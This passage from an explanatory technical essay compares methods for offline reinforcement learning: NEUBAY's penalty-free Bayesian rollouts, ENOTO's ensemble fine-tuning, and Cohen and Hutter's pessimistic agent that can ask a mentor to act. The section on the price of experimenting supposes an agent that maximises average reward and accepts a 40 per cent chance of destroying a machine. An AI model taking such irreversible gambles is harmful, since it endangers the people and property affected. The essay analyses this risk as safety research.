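A theorem in the same paper relates this to coverage, measured as the ratio of a model's error along a policy's path to its error on the data. Suppose one plausible model, with a probability of 0.9, has a squared error of 0.01 on both. Another, with a probability of 0.1, fits the data perfectly but has a squared error of 0.5 along the path. The second model's ratio is infinite, so a guarantee based on the worst ratio gives no finite bound. Averaging the errors before dividing gives 0.059/0.009, or about 6.6. The proof constructs a task where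 the Bayesian policy beats the worst-case policy by a margin that depends on the difference between the worst and averaged ratios, but it doesn't establish how common such tasks are.

### NEUBAY: a memory and long rollouts

The same researchers extended the idea from bandits to robot control in NEUBAY (from "neutral Bayesian"), the agent with a memory that failed on D4RL locomotion when its rollouts were short. It works as follows:

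1. The designer trains 128 dynamics models and keeps the 100 that predict held-out transitions best.
2. Each rollout starts from a recorded state, together with everything that happened earlier in that recording.
3. The algorithm draws one model and uses it for the whole rollout. MOPO, in contrast, draws a new model at every step, which would prevent the agent from using early steps to work out which model it is in.
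4. The actor chooses actions based on the history so far, and the algorithm subtracts no penalty from the predicted rewards.
5. The rollout stops when the models disagree more than they do anywhere in the dataset. It also stops at the episode's time limit or when a known rule, such as the definition of a fall, ends the episode.
6. The actor and critic train on the recorded beginning and the imagined continuation, with a weight that the designer tunes for each dataset.

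After deployment, the networks' weights stay fixed and the agent adapts only through its memory.

MOReL also stops rollouts where models disagree, but it then assigns a very low value to the stopping point. NEUBAY uses the critic's estimate there, without a penalty to prevent overestimation. Long rollouts reduce the effect of errors in this estimate through the same discounting that makes edge-of-reach states harmless. With γ = 0.99, about half of an error reaches the start of a 64-step rollout, and almost none reaches the start of a 512-step one. But the value at the start then depends more on the model's predicted rewards, which are useful only if the model stays accurate for that long.

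NEUBAY stabilises its models by applying layer normalisation inside them, which caps how far the predicted state can move in one step. The total movement over H steps therefore grows at most linearly with H. In tests on halfcheetah-medium-expert, predictions from models without this cap diverged after about ten steps. Capped predictions can be wrong too, so the method still needs the stopping rule.

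Episodes last up to 1,000 steps in 23 of the tasks. In 21 of these, the 75th percentile of rollout length was between 64 and 512 steps, and the longest rollouts ran for 256 to 1,000. The collapse with short rollouts also occurred outside D4RL locomotion. When rollouts stopped at the 90th percentile of the disagreement found in the data, instead of the maximum, scores fell to 5 or less on 16 datasets.

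NEUBAY still takes a minimum over critics, because it trains them with REDQ's target, which uses the lower estimate of two critics drawn from ten. The researchers regard this as a way to stabilise training, not as deliberate pessimism, and found that replacing REDQ with SAC made little difference. But SAC normally takes the minimum of two critics too, so this comparison doesn't show that NEUBAY would work without the minimum.

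### Which datasets favour it

The evaluation covered 33 datasets. NeoRL, a second locomotion benchmark, uses the same three simulated bodies as D4RL, but its data come from less varied policies and cover fewer situations. Adroit is a set of robotic-hand tasks.

| Benchmark | Datasets | NEUBAY | Best competing method |
|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL locomotion | 12 | 80.1 | 83.6 |
| NeoRL locomotion | 9 | 64.7 | 73.3 |
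| Adroit | 6 | 21.1 | 28.1 (model-based only) |
| AntMaze | 6 | 28.8 | 64.9 (model-based only) |

NEUBAY had a lower average than the best conservative method on all four benchmarks. It had the highest average score on seven individual datasets, and three of these gains were statistically significant. On walker2d-medium, for example, it scored 106.4 against a previous best of 95.5, but its standard deviation over six seeds was 23.0.

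Sorting the datasets by quality and coverage gives a clearer picture:

| Type of data | Datasets | NEUBAY among the best methods |
|---|---|---|
| Low quality | 11 | 5 |
| Medium quality, moderate coverage | 7 | 5 |
| Medium quality, narrow coverage | 15 | 3 |

The bandit example suggests that dropping pessimism should help most when the recorded behaviour is poor. The results support this only in part, since NEUBAY did best on medium-quality data with moderate coverage, which is varied enough for the models to predict the outcomes of new behaviour. In a bandit, one pull gives direct information about an arm, whereas a walking robot may need to take many unfamiliar actions in sequence before it learns whether a new gait is better.

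It is also unclear how much of NEUBAY's performance comes from adapting at test time. Removing the agent's memory lowered its score on D4RL locomotion from 80.1 to 75.8 and raised it slightly on NeoRL, from 64.7 to 66.8. Most of the locomotion score therefore doesn't depend on experimenting after deployment. But on the four AntMaze datasets where NEUBAY made progress, removing memory cut the average score from 43.2 to 1.3. The agent can't observe the goal's exact position in these tasks, so memory may help it search for the goal as well as adapt to errors in its models.

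Penalties also did the most harm on AntMaze. The smallest penalty tested reduced the average on the same four datasets from 43.2 to 5.0 but hardly changed the average on D4RL locomotion. Heavy penalties significantly lowered the scores on six of eight low-quality datasets. These comparisons keep the rest of the algorithm unchanged, so they are better evidence about pessimism than a ranking of different methods.

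Like those of many of the earlier methods, the main scores depend on simulator test runs, which the researchers used to tune two settings for each dataset.

### The price of experimenting after deployment

In the bandit, a bad trial lowers the reward by at most half a point on average, and the agent can go back to arm 0 on the next pull. Its memory starts empty in every episode, so it has to repeat the experiment each time. Repeated trials may be acceptable for software that recommends films, where a poor suggestion wastes a few seconds.

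Trying an untested action is not acceptable where one bad trial is irreversible. Suppose the first pull of arm 1 has a 40 per cent chance of destroying the machine, and arm 1 otherwise pays every time. Over 100 pulls, trying arm 1 earns 60 on average, while arm 0 earns 50. An agent that maximises the average would take the risk, even if it knew the odds exactly. A designer can assign a large negative reward to destroying the machine, but the agent must still predict that this could happen. Models trained on data without any such accident may all predict that the trial is harmless.

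*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* recommends NEUBAY for settings that permit test-time adaptation and suggests restoring the penalty where safety is critical. This brings back the original problem, because the penalty doesn't distinguish beneficial untried actions from harmful ones.

### Fine-tuning a pessimistic agent online

In offline-to-online learning, the agent trains on the dataset and then continues training in the environment. Unlike NEUBAY, it updates its networks after deployment, so it keeps what it learns from one episode to the next. The difficulty is deciding what to do with the pessimism it learned offline.

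*ENOTO* (Zhao, Hao and colleagues) shows the problem with CQL on walker2d-medium-expert. An agent that kept CQL's penalty during online training improved steadily but slowly, because the penalty continued to discourage unfamiliar actions. When an agent switched to ordinary SAC, which has no such penalty, its value estimates fluctuated violently and its performance dropped. Without the penalty, the critics overestimate actions outside the data, and the large errors in the first online updates can erase what the agent learned offline.

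ENOTO uses an ensemble to make the change more gradual. The offline agent is CQL with N critics, and it takes the minimum over all of them. At the switch to online training, the algorithm removes CQL's penalty but keeps the minimum, so the agent becomes SAC-N. Across nine locomotion datasets, this prevented the collapse and gave better final performance than continuing with ordinary CQL. On walker2d-medium-expert, SAC-N also chose a wider range of actions than CQL did.

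The agent still learned more slowly than standard online methods, so Zhao and colleagues compared five ways of computing the target from the N critics:

- the minimum of all the estimates
- their mean
- a randomly weighted average
- the minimum of a random pair, as in REDQ
- the average of the minima of all possible pairs

The mean and the randomly weighted average performed poorly. Both pair rules learned faster than the full minimum and stayed stable. ENOTO uses the average over all pairs because it was steadier on many datasets.

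With ten critics and independent, normally distributed errors, the full minimum subtracts an average of 1.54 standard deviations from the mean estimate, and the pair rule subtracts 0.56. Suppose an unfamiliar action's mean estimate is 8 points higher than a familiar one's, and its standard deviation is 7 points larger. The full minimum ranks it about 3 points below the familiar action, while the pair rule ranks it about 4 points above. An agent using the pair rule would therefore try the action and learn its value. If the standard deviation were 20 points larger instead of 7, the pair rule would also rank the action below the familiar one, whereas the plain mean would still favour it.

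ENOTO also adds SUNRISE, which weights each training target according to the critics' uncertainty. SUNRISE gave the highest overall return of the three exploration methods tested, which included OAC's upper bound.

The experiments used a million offline training steps, followed by 250,000 steps in the environment, with five seeds. Compared with agents that started from scratch, the pretrained agent began with a good policy and improved quickly. ENOTO also learned faster than the other fine-tuning methods on most of the locomotion datasets. On hopper-medium-expert, most methods got worse after the switch to online training. The exception was Cal-QL, which keeps its pessimistic values at a realistic scale during offline training, but its online gains on the locomotion tasks were small.

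Some of the competing methods lacked complete published code, so Zhao and colleagues partly relied on public reimplementations, whose results may differ slightly from the originals. The main comparison also combines several changes, so it can't show how much each contributes. The comparison of target rules is more informative, and it agrees with REDQ's results that a mild minimum can work better than a strong one or none when new data are arriving.

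Fine-tuning still requires the agent to make its own mistakes. A milder penalty lets it try both better and harmful actions sooner.

### Asking a mentor

A third option is to let a mentor take the first risk. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an idealised agent that can hand control at any step to a mentor, which may be a human or a policy already known to be safe.

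The agent starts with a possibly infinite list of world-models and a prior probability for each. A world-model predicts the next observation and reward from the entire history, so the environment may change over time and need never repeat a state. After each step, the agent updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule. It then selects models from most to least probable until their total probability exceeds a threshold β. If the probabilities are 0.6, 0.25, 0.1, 0.04 and 0.01, a β of 0.8 selects two models and a β of 0.9 selects three.

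The agent follows the policy with the highest worst-case value over the models it keeps:

π = argmax min V_ν(π), with the maximum over policies π and the minimum over the models ν that it keeps.

The agent takes one minimum over whole models rather than a new one at every step. Raising β adds models to that minimum and makes the agent more pessimistic, much as adding critics does in SAC-N. But a model that predicts badly loses probability and eventually drops out of the minimum, while every critic in SAC-N stays in it throughout training.

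To decide whether to ask for help, the agent proceeds in four steps:

1. It draws one world-model at random according to the current probabilities.
2. It also draws a model of how the mentor behaves, based on the mentor's past actions.
3. It computes X, the value of following that mentor in that world, and compares it with Y, its own worst-case value.
4. It asks the mentor to act if X exceeds Y plus a random positive number, or if Y is zero.

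Cohen and Hutter scale values between 0 and 1, and suggest drawing the random number uniformly between 0 and 2. If X is 0.8 and Y is 0.5, the agent asks with 15 per cent probability. If X is only 0.55, the probability is 2.5 per cent. The agent thus asks more often when the mentor might do much better, and it always asks when every course of action could have a value of 0.

### What the mentor guarantee promises

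Cohen and Hutter prove that, in the long run, the agent's own policy does at least as well as the mentor's and the probability of asking for help falls to zero. They also prove a safety result that does not require a definition of disaster.

Let E be any event that has not yet happened, and let μ_E be a world-model that makes the same predictions as the true model μ until E happens, then predicts zero reward forever. Until E happens, the two models fit the history equally well, so no evidence can make μ_E less probable relative to μ. If β is high enough, the agent keeps μ_E in its set of models. Any action that would cause E then has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent chooses another action or asks the mentor.

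The probability that the agent itself ever causes E for the first time is at most

(1 − β) / (c_E w(μ)),

where w(μ) is the prior probability of the true model and c_E is the prior probability of μ_E divided by that of μ. If w(μ) is 0.01 and c_E is 0.001, keeping the risk below 1 per cent takes a β of 0.9999999. If the mentor first acts for long enough to raise the true model's probability to 0.5, a β of 0.999995 is sufficient. Because the prior probabilities of all the models add up to 1, c_E must be tiny for some events, so no single β below 1 gives a useful bound for every possible event.

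The proof doesn't depend on E being bad, so a sufficiently pessimistic agent avoids unprecedented improvements for the same reason it avoids unprecedented disasters. In the two-armed bandit, the agent would probably never pull arm 1 unless the mentor had done so first.

The agent can still outperform its mentor by choosing better among the actions the mentor takes. Suppose the mentor picks between two actions by tossing a fair coin, and one gives a reward of 1 and the other a reward of 1/2. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent ends up choosing the better action more than half the time, for any value of β. This is possible because the mentor has demonstrated both actions.

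### What the mentor guarantee assumes

The practical value of the performance guarantee depends on the mentor's competence. The guarantee assumes almost nothing about the mentor's skill, so it ensures only that the agent will match that skill, and an agent with a poor mentor may end up with a poor policy. The agent is also compared with what the mentor could achieve from the agent's current situation. If the agent's earlier actions have led somewhere bad, matching the mentor from there may not be worth much.

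The safety guarantee covers only the first occurrence of an event, and it excludes events that the mentor causes. If a mentor makes a serious mistake once in 10,000 requests, there is a 39 per cent chance that it happens at least once in 5,000 requests. After that, the event has a precedent, and the theorem no longer rules out the agent repeating it. The mentor must also be trustworthy in every situation where the agent asks for help, including situations that the mentor would never have got into alone.

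The theorems require the true environment to be among the agent's world-models and the mentor's true policy to be among its models of the mentor. The rewards the agent receives must stay above some positive minimum, so that a predicted reward of zero is worse than anything it has experienced. For the safety result, the set of world-models must also include μ_E, which limits the guarantee to events that such models can detect with the computing resources allowed. The results on performance and requests for help hold only in the limit, with no bound on how long the agent takes to match the mentor or how many requests it makes on the way.

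Cohen and Hutter acknowledge that the agent is computationally intractable except with very simple sets of models, and they hope that practical approximations will preserve its behaviour. An ensemble of networks is an obvious candidate, but the safety proof requires a model that fits everything seen so far and still predicts disaster from the new action. A hundred networks trained on the same data may include no such model, since they can all share the same error. RAMBO's adversarial training does search for models of this kind, but it isn't guaranteed to find the one the proof requires.
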